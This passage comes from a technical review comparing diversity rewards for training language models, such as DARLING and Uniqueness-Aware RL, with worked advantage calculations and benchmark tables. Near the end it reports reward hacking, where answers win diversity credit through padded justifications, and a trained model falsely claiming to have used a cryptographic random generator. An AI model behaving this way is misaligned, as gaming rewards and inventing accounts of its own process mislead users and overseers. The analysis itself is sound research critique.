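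Training compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean and does not reinforce the total, so the argument from totals is less decisive than it looks. In the split of seven and one, the 1/n bonuses are 0.14 for each of the seven and 1 for the lone rollout. Subtracting their mean of 0.25 leaves −0.11 and +0.75. With 1/√n, the results are −0.08 and +0.54. Both formulas push the model towards an even split, and 1/n pushes harder, although its total does not depend on how even the split is. The larger concern is that both totals rise with every extra class. If a judge wrongly separates eight copies of one solution into eight classes, the total goes from 1 to 8 under 1/n and from 2.83 to 8 under 1/√n.

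Class sizes are whole numbers, which forces a judge to decide that two solutions are either the same or different. *SetPO* (2026) replaces class size with what it calls local mass, the average similarity between an answer and the answers the model tends to produce, with each similarity between 0 and 1. If every similarity is 0 or 1, an answer's mass is the fraction of answers in its class. With partial similarities, solutions A, B and C from the earlier example no longer have to fit into classes. If A and B have a similarity of 0.5, B and C also have 0.5, and A and C have 0, the average over the three solutions is 0.5 for A and C and 0.67 for B. The method's objective gives the most protection to answers with little mass. The drawback is that the method depends entirely on the similarity scores, which *SetPO* takes from embeddings and not from a judge that compares strategies.

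### An older idea from evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation improves a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly copying and varying the better ones, but the population also tends to crowd around one good solution. Fitness sharing counters this by dividing each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates, so the members of a crowded region split its reward. The 1/n bonus applies the same rule to strategies. Novelty search, in its original form, rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, and quality-diversity algorithms combine novelty with performance by keeping an archive of good solutions of many kinds. Hu and colleagues name both as forerunners of their method, which they describe as bringing a similar bias into the training of language models. The comparison also points to two weaknesses in Uniqueness-Aware RL. First, it divides an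 advantage, which is negative for wrong answers, while fitness sharing divides a raw score, which is usually zero or more. Second, a group of eight rollouts has no archive. A strategy that the model uses 2% of the time appears in only about 15% of groups and can't be rewarded in the others.

### A group with right and wrong answers

The formulas are easiest to compare on a single group. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a problem. Six use strategy A, and four of those are right. One uses strategy B and is right, and one uses strategy C and is wrong.

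Five of the eight rollouts are right, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO gives each right answer (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77 and each wrong one (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29. Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1 divides these numbers by 6 for strategy A and leaves them unchanged for B and C. Under DARLING, each rollout that uses A differs from two of the seven others, so its diversity is 2/7, while B and C have a diversity of 1. The rewards are 0.29 for a right answer with A, 1 for the right answer with B, and 0 for the three wrong answers. Subtracting the mean of 0.27 gives the last column.

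| Rollouts | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL, α = 1 | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A, right (4) | +0.77 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Strategy B, right (1) | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Strategy A, wrong (2) | −1.29 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Strategy C, wrong (1) | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.27 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation and the columns are therefore on different scales. GRPO reinforces right answers with A and B equally. Uniqueness-Aware RL reinforces the lone B six times as strongly as each right answer with A. DARLING reinforces it 41 times as strongly, because each right answer with A gets a reward of 0.29, which is barely above the group's mean.

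Summing the advantages of a strategy's solutions gives a rough idea of whether the strategy becomes more likely, since Huang, Xu and Li found that solutions using the same method tend to reinforce each other. For strategy A the sum is +0.52 under GRPO, +0.09 under Uniqueness-Aware RL and −0.46 under DARLING. DARLING therefore makes strategy A less likely overall, even though it was right four times out of six. That is a reasonable way to make room for other strategies if B is as good as A, but the evidence for B here is a single success.

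The two methods differ most on wrong answers. Uniqueness-Aware RL penalizes the lone failure with C six times as much as each failure with A. Hu and colleagues correctly note that wrong rollouts keep a negative advantage whatever their weight, but the size of the penalty now depends on how many other rollouts used the same strategy. C gets −1.29 under both methods, while each failure with A gets a smaller penalty than under GRPO. As a result, the largest advantage in the group, in absolute value, is the penalty for trying an unusual strategy and failing, and a model that is going to be wrong is penalized less if it uses a common strategy.

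This works against the purpose of the method. A model often fails at first with a strategy it seldom uses, and C might be a good approach with one arithmetic error. Lowering α reduces the effect but does not remove it. At α = 0.5, the rare failure still receives about 2.4 times the penalty of a common one.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) would rule this out, on the principle that diversity is worth having only among correct answers. The paper argues that an ordinary bonus for randomness lowers correctness because it encourages variety everywhere. The paper instead subtracts γ × log π_base from the reward of a correct rollout and leaves the reward of a wrong one unchanged. π_base is the probability that the original, untrained model gives to that exact text, and γ sets the size of the bonus. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the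 less likely a correct rollout was, the more it gains. This measure of rarity uses no judge, so an unusual wording counts as much as an unusual strategy.

Applying that principle to Uniqueness-Aware RL is harder than it sounds. One option is to divide only the positive advantages. Each wrong answer then gets −1.29, and the three penalties add up to three times the sum of the positive advantages, whereas the two sums cancel under GRPO. Another is to divide the reward by the class size before subtracting the mean. The wrong answers then all get −0.21 and B gets +0.79, but the right answers with A drop to −0.04, so this option treats all failures alike but slightly penalizes common correct answers.

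The bonuses that Lee and colleagues tested avoid both problems in this group. If the 1/√n bonus has the same weight as correctness, each right answer with A earns 1 + 1/√4 = 1.5, the right answer with B earns 2 and the wrong answers earn 0. The mean is 1, so the advantages before any division are +0.5, +1 and −1. The common right answers with A still get a clearly positive signal because the bonus only adds to the reward for correctness.

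### When every answer is right

If all eight rollouts are correct, six with strategy A and two with strategy B, the GRPO advantages are all zero, and dividing them by class size leaves them at zero. Uniqueness-Aware RL therefore learns nothing from this group, even though the rollouts are strong evidence that both strategies work.

Groups in which every rollout is correct are common once a model can solve a problem. At a success rate of 95%, all eight rollouts in a group are correct 66% of the time. Uniqueness-Aware RL can therefore change the balance between strategies mainly on problems that the model still sometimes gets wrong. On the rest it does no harm, because GRPO also stops updating the model there.

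DARLING does act on this group. Rollouts with A have a diversity of 2/7 and those with B have 6/7, so their rewards are 0.29 and 0.86, and the group's mean reward is 0.43. The advantages are −0.14 for A and +0.43 for B, so training makes each of the six correct solutions with A less likely.

Total probability is fixed, so moving some of it to another strategy means discouraging correct answers that use the first. This effect disappears once the split is four and four. It is harmless if the strategies are equally reliable. Suppose instead that A gives the right answer 90% of the time and B 30% of the time. A rollout's average reward is its success rate times the chance that another rollout uses the other strategy. When the model uses A 75% of the time, the average rewards are 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for A and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 for B. In a large group, training would then favour neither strategy,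 and the model would be right 75% of the time, against 90% if it always used A. The reward permits this loss, but Li and colleagues' experiments in mathematics found better single-answer accuracy than GRPO on average, so any such loss was smaller than the gains elsewhere.

### When every answer falls into one class

DARLING's description leaves a gap when the judge finds all eight rollouts equivalent, which gives each a diversity of zero. If Norm leaves zero unchanged, every reward and advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. This happens even if four of the eight are right and four wrong, where GRPO would give advantages of +1 and −1. Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1 would give +0.125 and −0.125, which are small but have the correct signs.

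The quality signal weakens before that point. Under DARLING, the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer in the same class equals the class's diversity, which is 2/7 for a class of six and 1/7 for a class of seven. A model that has settled on one method for a problem therefore gets little extra reward for carrying it out correctly.

The paper specifies only that Norm produces values between 0 and 1, so Norm could, for instance, map the lowest diversity to 0.1, which would keep some signal in a uniform group. The README of the released code, *DARLING*, names the script that computes the reward, partition_reward_vllm_serve.py, but does not describe the normalization. Anyone reproducing the method should check how that script treats a uniform group before training, because such groups are probably frequent in mathematics, where the coverage scores that Lee and colleagues measured after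 GRPO were below 2.

### Multiplying or adding

DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, while DIVER adds a diversity score to the quality reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, multiplication gives a wrong answer nothing for being different, but addition can reward it. In the first worked group, if the reward is correctness plus DARLING's diversity share, the lone failure with C gets 0 + 1 = 1, compared with 1.29 for a correct answer with A. Its advantage is −0.09, so training barely discourages it. If diversity counts double, C gets 2, the correct answers with A get 1.57, and the wrong answer has a positive advantage of 0.45. An additive bonus therefore needs either a carefully chosen weight or a rule, like the one Lee and colleagues used, that only correct answers receive it.

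Li and colleagues give a different reason for multiplying. In open-ended tasks, a reward model's scores and the diversity share have different ranges, so one of them would dominate a simple sum. They tested addition on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by first standardising both numbers (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4-turbo, the win rate after a correction for length was 55.2% with multiplication and 53.2% with addition. On NoveltyBench, multiplication led to 5.49 distinct answers and addition to 5.23. On the creative-writing part of ArenaHard v2.0, addition was slightly ahead, at 69.2% against 68.8%.

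These differences are small. A win rate near 55% on 805 requests has a margin of error of about three points, and Li and colleagues trained one model for each method. Both versions also scored far above ordinary GRPO on NoveltyBench. The comparison may understate how well addition works, because standardising the two rewards involves dividing by a standard deviation, which Li and colleagues found harmful in a separate test. They prefer multiplication mostly because it is simpler, since it needs no weight to balance the two rewards.

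Multiplying quality by diversity is less simple in open-ended tasks, because the result depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Li and colleagues describe their quality reward as Bradley–Terry style, meaning that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Adding the same number to every score leaves these predictions unchanged. It also leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged when the score alone is the reward, because GRPO subtracts the mean. But it can change which answer has the higher product. If a common answer with a diversity of 2/7 scores 3 and a rare answer with a diversity of 1 scores 2, the products are 0.86 and 2, so the rare answer earns more. Subtracting 5 from both scores makes the products −0.57 and −3, so the common answer earns more, because higher diversity lowers the product when the score is negative.

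Adding a large constant has the opposite effect. If both scores rise by 10, the products are 3.71 and 12, and diversity counts for far more than quality. The reward model's zero point therefore implicitly sets the balance between the two goals. The printed formula does not fix the zero point, so a balance that worked with one reward model may not carry over to another.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes gating the diversity reward by quality instead of multiplying the two. The method sets a quality threshold for each prompt. Answers above it receive a quality bonus and credit for diversity, while answers below it receive only a quality signal. The threshold acts somewhat like a verifier for tasks where quality varies continuously. It also prevents an off-topic answer from making up for poor quality by being unusual, which can happen when the two rewards are simply added.

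The same method measures diversity by an answer's distance to the closest other answer in the group, instead of its average distance to all of them. If eight answers consist of four pairs of duplicates, DARLING gives each answer a diversity of 6/7, although half of them are redundant. Using the distance to the closest answer gives each a diversity near zero. This strongly penalizes a single repetition and makes the score depend heavily on one comparison. *Forty Shades of Blue* computes its distances with a small embedding model and adds separate penalties for excessive length, answers in the wrong language and faulty formatting. These penalties suggest that its designers did not trust the gate alone to stop a model from exploiting the reward.

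### Why DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so every group ends up with the same spread. Li and colleagues show why this can do damage by writing each reward as r_i = f_i + ε_i, where f_i is the true quality of the answer and ε_i is random error with variance τ². The variance of the rewards in a group is then about Var(f) + τ². If the answers differ greatly in quality, most of the variance reflects those differences and the division does little harm. If they are almost equally good, most of the variance is error, and the division scales that error up to the size of a real difference in quality. Eight equally good stories whose scores differ by a few hundredths would produce advantages as large as those of eight stories of very different quality.

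The division also amplifies a judge's mistakes. If eight correct solutions all use the same strategy but the classifier wrongly labels one pair as different, the two solutions in that pair have a diversity of 1/7 and the other six have 0. Without the division, their advantages are +0.11 and −0.04, a quarter of the +0.43 and −0.14 in the group that really did contain two strategies, split six and two. With the division, both groups give exactly +1.73 and −0.58, so one mistaken verdict affects the model as much as the discovery of a second strategy. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and the classifiers disagreed with their test labels on 11% to 22% of pairs, so a mistake somewhere in the group is very likely.

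Uniqueness-Aware RL also divides by the standard deviation, but it is less exposed to this problem because it computes that deviation from the verifier's rewards, before using the judge's classes. A wrong class can change the size of an advantage by a factor of up to eight, but it cannot create an advantage when the rewards are all equal or turn a positive advantage negative.

Li and colleagues tested the division in their open-ended experiments, using the same Llama model and training prompts. The table shows the results for GRPO alone and with the classifier's diversity reward.

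| Training reward | Divides by the standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard v2.0, creative writing | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 with the diversity reward, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 without it. This fits the explanation above, because the classifier's errors add noise that the quality reward does not contain. It doesn't prove the explanation, since changing the scale of the advantages also changes how fast the model learns.

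The table also shows that much of DARLING's improvement in writing quality comes from removing the division rather than from the classifier. DARLING beat standard GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, but GRPO without the division closes 3.8 points of that gap. In creative writing on ArenaHard, removing the division from GRPO cuts DARLING's lead from 7.7 points to 0.7, well within the margin of error. The diversity reward does account for almost all of the extra distinct answers.

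Li and colleagues found that the division made almost no difference in mathematics. GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters reached an average pass@1 of 23.4% with it and 23.5% without it, and pass@128 was 53.4% either way. They attribute this to the verifier's rewards, which are 0 or 1 and contain no noise. But that test used GRPO without a diversity reward. Under DARLING, a correct solution can earn 2/7 or 6/7 depending on the classifier's verdicts, so the classifier's errors add noise to the reward. The example with one mistaken pair suggests that keeping the division would do harm in mathematics too.

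## Results in open-ended and creative writing

Open-ended requests are a hard test for a diversity reward because no verifier can confirm that an unusual answer is also good. Li and colleagues trained Meta's open models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts sampled at random from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The models wrote eight rollouts per prompt. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored their quality, and the ModernBERT classifier identified which were equivalent. Training went through the prompts ten times, so each model learned from about 800,000 scored rollouts. Li and colleagues compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO and two earlier methods for preserving variety, DivPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness.

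### The two rival methods

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which builds on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It usually pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead forms a set of answers with scores near the top and another with scores near the bottom, then prefers the most unusual answer in the top set and rejects the most typical answer in the bottom set. A threshold controls the size of the sets. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, the top set holds answers scoring at least 7 and the bottom set holds those scoring at most 3.

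In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation 10,000 times. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Averaged over the three attributes, the share of unique values was 24.1% before further training, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, with both methods using fresh samples at every training step. The paper calls the difference between DPO and DivPO a 45.6% improvement, but it is 45.6 percentage points, and the share after DivPO was more than six times the share after DPO.

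DivPO can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by the frequency of its words, or by asking a language model. The language model did worst in a task that asked for five keywords for a story, raising the number of unique words by 2% over the untrained model, compared with 35% for the probability measure. However, counting unique words could miss differences in meaning that the language model had detected.

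GRPO-Unlikeliness ranks the rollouts in a group by their probability under the current model. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, designed it for writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Their reward is

reward_i = correctness_i × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank_i) / G)

where G is the group size and rank runs from 1 for the most probable rollout to G for the least probable. In a group of eight, the most probable correct proof earns 0.78 and the least probable earns 1, while a wrong proof earns nothing whatever its rank. The method needs no judge, but it can't tell a rare idea from a rare phrasing. It also tends to treat long answers as rare, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

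### What the benchmarks measure

The main results come from four benchmarks. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o compares a model's answers with a baseline's, as on AlpacaEval 2.0. ArenaHard's 750 prompts are split between difficult technical problems and creative writing, and Li and colleagues report results on the creative-writing prompts. The creative-writing part of EQ-Bench has 32 prompts, chosen to expose weaknesses in areas such as humour and romance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares pairs of answers, and the comparisons are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

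NoveltyBench's distinct-answer score counts how many different answers a model gives in ten attempts at a prompt, so the maximum is 10. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts and took the other 1,000 from WildChat. The handwritten prompts ask for random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing and opinions. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 2.88, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.76, and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 6.74.

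A high count of distinct answers doesn't mean the answers are good. NoveltyBench also has a utility score based on the quality of each new answer, with no credit for repeats and less weight on later answers. Llama-3.2-1B gave more distinct answers than the larger Llama-3.1-8B but had a lower utility score, 2.81 compared with 3.76. Li and colleagues mainly use the distinct count because they consider the reward model behind the utility score vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers.

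### DARLING's main results

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard v2.0, creative | ArenaHard v1.0, creative | EQ-Bench (Elo) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 31.9% | 7.1% | 30.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 39.7% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 724 | 3.53 |
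| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 905 | 5.49 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 44.6% | 17.7% | 64.9% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 84.2% | 76.4% | 1346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 85.7% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Here "untrained" means the released instruction-following model before this round of training. DARLING has the best score in every column at both model sizes. Each competing method preserved more variety than GRPO but had a lower win rate than GRPO on AlpacaEval.

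On the 8B model, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, while DARLING ended 0.21 above the starting point. That rise is too small to be good evidence of an increase, because the score can shift by almost half a point between set-ups. Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained 70B model at 2.49, while Li and colleagues got 2.95. DARLING added 1.31 distinct answers on the 70B model, which repeated itself much more before training. This gain is larger than the difference between set-ups, so DARLING does seem to have increased this model's diversity.

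The largest gain in quality is on EQ-Bench, where the 8B model reached 905 under DARLING and 659 under GRPO. By the standard Elo formula, a 246-point gap means winning about 80% of comparisons. Claude rated the DARLING model's stories especially highly for originality and avoiding clichés, compared with models of similar Elo. But EQ-Bench's 32 prompts are a small sample, and GRPO's own gains varied widely by benchmark. GRPO raised the 8B model's creative win rate on ArenaHard v2.0 from 7.1% to 61.1%, but its EQ-Bench rating by only 23 points.

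Three other results limit the claim that diversity training improves quality. First, as the previous section showed, much of the AlpacaEval gain over standard GRPO came from dropping the division by the standard deviation. Second, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons on ArenaHard's technical prompts and GRPO won 33.9%, so the gain in quality did not extend to every kind of request. Third, the models probably learned to write longer answers. AlpacaEval's length correction lowers the win rate by 0.7 points for the untrained 8B model, 8.3 for GRPO and 10.2 for DARLING. The corrected figures in the table account for this, but they only estimate how the judge would have voted on answers of equal length.

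### Could a higher temperature do the same?

Raising the sampling temperature is a much easier way to get varied answers, but it usually lowers their quality. To check whether DARLING did more than make the output more random, Li and colleagues sampled from each model at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. They then plotted the number of distinct answers against the quality score from NoveltyBench's reward model, with one curve per model. If DARLING only added randomness, its points would lie further along the GRPO model's curve. Instead, DARLING's curve showed better quality and more distinct answers than the curves for GRPO and the untrained model, at both model sizes.

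The main table reports AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores at a temperature of 0.6 and NoveltyBench scores at 1.0, so a user who samples at one temperature might not get both benefits. The sweep also fixes this weakness by measuring quality and variety at the same settings, but it relies on the reward model that Li and colleagues call vulnerable to reward hacking.

The DARLING paper does not compare its method with asking the model for a different answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when a user did this with the earlier answers still in the conversation. This requires no training, but the model must generate the answers one after another, whereas DARLING's answers are independent samples that a user can generate at the same time.

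### The same labels in training and testing

The classifier that set DARLING's diversity reward and the one that counts classes in NoveltyBench were trained on the same 1,000 labelled pairs. They have different architectures, so some of their mistakes will differ. But both would learn any habits of the labellers, such as treating a new justification as a new answer. A model trained for ten passes on the first classifier's reward could therefore score well on the second without giving readers more choice.

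This makes it hard to interpret DARLING's lead over rewards that don't use a classifier. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead, judged quality was about the same, but the model gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. The classifier may be better at recognising real differences, or it may just be closer to the test.

For the benchmark, Li and colleagues still used the original classifier with its 512-token limit, although answers could run to 4,096 tokens. If the benchmark cuts off long answers to fit, the classifier could put two answers in different classes because they begin differently, even if they later make the same recommendation.

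The quality scores are somewhat more independent because GPT-4o and Claude did not supply the training reward. They are still language model judgments, though, and the published samples show why that is a limitation.

### What the trained model wrote

In one NoveltyBench prompt, the user asks which shop to check first for a leather wallet and wants one suggestion without the whole thought process. Before training with DARLING, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a justification of about 30 to 60 words.

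Three shops are more useful than one, but the justifications ignore part of the request. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, though both mention the warranty and the product range or design. The two answers are probably equivalent under NoveltyBench's rule, because someone who wanted a single name would gain almost nothing from the second.

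In the next sample, the prompt is to pick a number between 1 and 100. The untrained model picked 53 every time, and the trained model picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of the trained model's four answers include the claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator. This explanation is invented, because the model had no tool for drawing a number between 1 and 100, although the program that samples its tokens does use random numbers. Both answers of 53 contain the same false explanation.

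A third prompt is a request for a random animal. The untrained model chose the quokka four times, while the trained model chose the quokka twice and the axolotl and narwhal once each. One of the quokka answers also discusses the animal's habitats and the threats to its mainland population.

These samples suggest how a model could earn the diversity reward without changing its choice. The classifier reads the entire answer, so it can't tell one bare "53" from another, but two long explanations can differ in many ways. The reward model may also have favoured the longer answers. Li and colleagues show samples from only the trained and untrained models, so readers can't separate the effect of the diversity reward from that of ordinary quality training. In either case, a good quality judge should have marked down an invented explanation. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tries to improve the quality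 half of the reward for stories by using a reward model that writes an analysis of several aspects of quality instead of only returning a score.

The creative-writing sample has a similar fault. The prompt, as Li and colleagues summarise it, asks for a first-person story about two art students working in a darkroom. They compare an excerpt from the 8B model after DARLING with one from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is about fifty times larger, without DARLING training. The 8B model's excerpt has more striking imagery, including a photograph in which flowers seem to grow inside skin, but it is in the third person, while the larger model's excerpt follows the instruction. A judge that rewards originality might well prefer the 8B model's excerpt despite this error, and many readers would too.

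### A second laboratory's run

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained their own DARLING model at Lila Sciences, starting from Qwen3-8B and using 21,075 open-ended prompts, a different reward model and a ModernBERT equivalence classifier. They then sampled 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 handwritten prompts. A larger Qwen model graded quality out of 100, and the benchmark's usual classifier counted the distinct answers.

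| Model | Quality | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 90.5 ± 1.4 | 18.1 ± 3.4 |
| DARLING | 93.6 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 3.3 |
| Embedding-distance reward | 87.5 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 3.6 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 ± 1.6 | 39.5 ± 3.3 |

DARLING had the highest quality, but its rise in distinct answers is within the margin of error. Two embedding-based measures, which don't depend on the NoveltyBench labels, were also almost unchanged. DARLING also ended near its starting point in the original 8B experiment. Albalak and colleagues did not train a quality-only GRPO model, so their experiment doesn't show how much variety DARLING preserved. But it gives little reason to expect DARLING to make an 8B model more varied than it was before training.

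The embedding-distance reward multiplies an answer's quality by its average distance from the others in its group. The model trained with it produced far more distinct answers than DARLING, as counted by a classifier trained on the same labels used for DARLING's reward. Sharing labels with the test therefore did not give DARLING an advantage in this comparison. But the embedding-distance model's more varied answers tended to be very short, sometimes a single line when the prompt asked for a scene.

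Two details of the rerun may have weakened DARLING. First, the paper's formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation, and the paper states that all its methods differ only in the reward. If this applies to DARLING as well, the run kept a step that cut the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35 in Li and colleagues' own test. Second, Albalak and colleagues multiplied diversity by the reward model's raw score, while their other methods treated a score of −5 as the borderline for acceptable quality. Answers scoring between −5 and 0 would therefore count as acceptable but still have negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by diversity favours typical answers over rare ones.

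Albalak and colleagues found that the DARLING model's answers were typically long and heavily formatted across the benchmark, as in the Llama samples. When asked to imagine being a time traveller and describe the first thing it noticed, the model produced a numbered list with bold headings, survival percentages and cost comparisons. The Qwen judge was instructed to consider conciseness and whether the answer followed the request, but it gave this answer 98 out of 100.

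Albalak and colleagues' method, creative priming, leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, such as advice to build the scene around an object that shouldn't exist in that era. They counted answers that were good, distinct and unlike anything the untrained model wrote. Creative priming produced 16.1 such answers out of 64, and DARLING produced 1.8. This measure is closer to creative priming's goal than to DARLING's, because DARLING never compares its answers with the untrained model's. When the researchers added a reward based on that comparison, DARLING's count rose to 16.4, but its quality fell to 88.4.

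### Naming the ways in which stories differ

A DARLING classifier judges whether two stories differ but does not identify how. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) use a language-model judge to label each story by genre, tone and style, and to identify its named characters and places. The labels cover nine genres, three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral) and three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy). The judge agreed with human labels 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. Both figures are higher than those for equivalence judges, perhaps because labelling a story as humorous is easier than deciding whether two stories are equivalent.

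The reward encourages an even spread over the categories. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is four, three and three. To score a story's tone, take the difference between the number of stories with that tone and the nearer target (three or four), divide it by 6, and subtract the result from 1. If all ten stories are sombre, each scores 0. Stories also earn more for named entities that few others use. A story receives the diversity reward only if it passes at least two of three basic quality checks: following the prompt, reaching an ending and leaving out comments about the writing itself.

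Unlike DARLING's rule, this one can discourage a new category. Suppose five stories are sombre, four are humorous and one is neutral. The sombre stories score 0.83, the humorous ones 1 and the neutral one 0.67, because a count of one is further from the target than a count of five. The group's average is 0.88, so the tone part of the reward discourages the only neutral story. The problem arises mainly when the tones are more evenly spread, because a lone exception earns more than the others when nearly all the stories share one tone.

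Before the reinforcement learning, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the underlying model on 18 million tokens of fiction and then restored part of its ability to follow instructions. The table shows how much each step contributed for Llama-3.1-8B. Coverage is the average share of the available genres, tones and styles found in ten stories. Embedding distance is a separate measure that was not part of the full method's reward.

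| Training | Quality checks | Coverage | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.452 | 0.125 |
| Fiction only | 0.742 | 0.557 | 0.174 |
| Judge-based reward only | 0.994 | 0.478 | 0.167 |
| Fiction, then embedding-distance reward | 0.959 | 0.491 | 0.230 |
| Fiction, then judge-based reward | 0.990 | 0.672 | 0.226 |

The judge-based reward had little effect on coverage on its own. It worked much better after fiction training had widened the model's range, as one would expect, because the method can only reinforce stories the model writes. Replacing the judge with embedding distance left the stories' embedding distance almost unchanged but greatly reduced coverage. The coverage comparison is biased towards the judge-based reward, because coverage and the reward count the same categories.

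Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also had three evaluators rate sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings compared the full method with a diversity-aware version of DPO and with DQO, both trained on the same data. DQO rewards the spread of a whole group of answers, and *Forty Shades of Blue* points out that it gives every answer in the group the same diversity reward, so it can't single out the unusual ones. For diversity, the full method scored 3.87, the DPO variant 2.95 and DQO 2.82. For quality, they scored 4.02, 1.79 and 4.01. The evaluators did not see stories from DARLING or the untrained model, so the ratings don't show how the method compares with either.

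The three methods ranked in the same order on human ratings as on the judge-based diversity score. The DPO variant ranked first on embedding distance, although almost none of its stories reached an ending. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers may be reluctant to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are poor.

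## Results in mathematics, physics and medicine

In mathematics a program can check whether an answer is right, which removes the doubts about quality raised by the writing results. The doubts about diversity remain, because Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both rely mainly on pass@k, which doesn't measure how a model solved a problem.

### DARLING on four mathematics contests

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They used 10,000 DeepScaleR problems, after dropping questions that refer to missing figures. Each model went through the problems ten times and wrote eight rollouts per problem. The program Math-Verify gave each rollout a quality reward of 1 or 0, and the classifier trained on Llama's verdicts supplied the diversity score.

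They tested the models on 675 questions from OlympiadBench and 30 each from three 2025 contests: AIME (a US qualifying exam), HMMT (the Harvard–MIT tournament) and BRUMO (from Brown University). They chose these tests because the questions came out at about the same time as Qwen3, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. That reason doesn't apply to OlympiadBench, which dates from 2024. For each question they sampled 256 answers and estimated pass@k with the unbiased estimator. The table gives the mean over the four tests.

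| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 15.4% | 30.5% | 40.6% | 50.2% |
| | GRPO | 23.4% | 36.3% | 44.3% | 53.4% |
| | DARLING | 26.9% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 19.3% | 35.3% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| | GRPO | 32.2% | 46.1% | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| | DARLING | 36.1% | 51.0% | 61.1% | 70.2% |

DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points at pass@1 and 7.6 points at pass@128 on the smaller model, and by 3.9 and 10.2 points on the larger one. The text of the September 2025 version gives 1.9 points for the larger model at pass@1, but the figures for the separate contests average to 3.9. The OlympiadBench figure may be too high, because DARLING's lead there drops abruptly from 5.8 points at pass@1 to 3.0 at pass@2. If it is, that would explain part of the discrepancy.

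The untrained 4B model's HMMT scores must contain a mistake. They rise from 3.45% at two attempts to 4.54% at four and 7.90% at eight, so each extra attempt adds an average of 0.55 points at first and then 0.84. An extra attempt can never add more than the one before it, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. This error doesn't affect the comparison between DARLING and GRPO.

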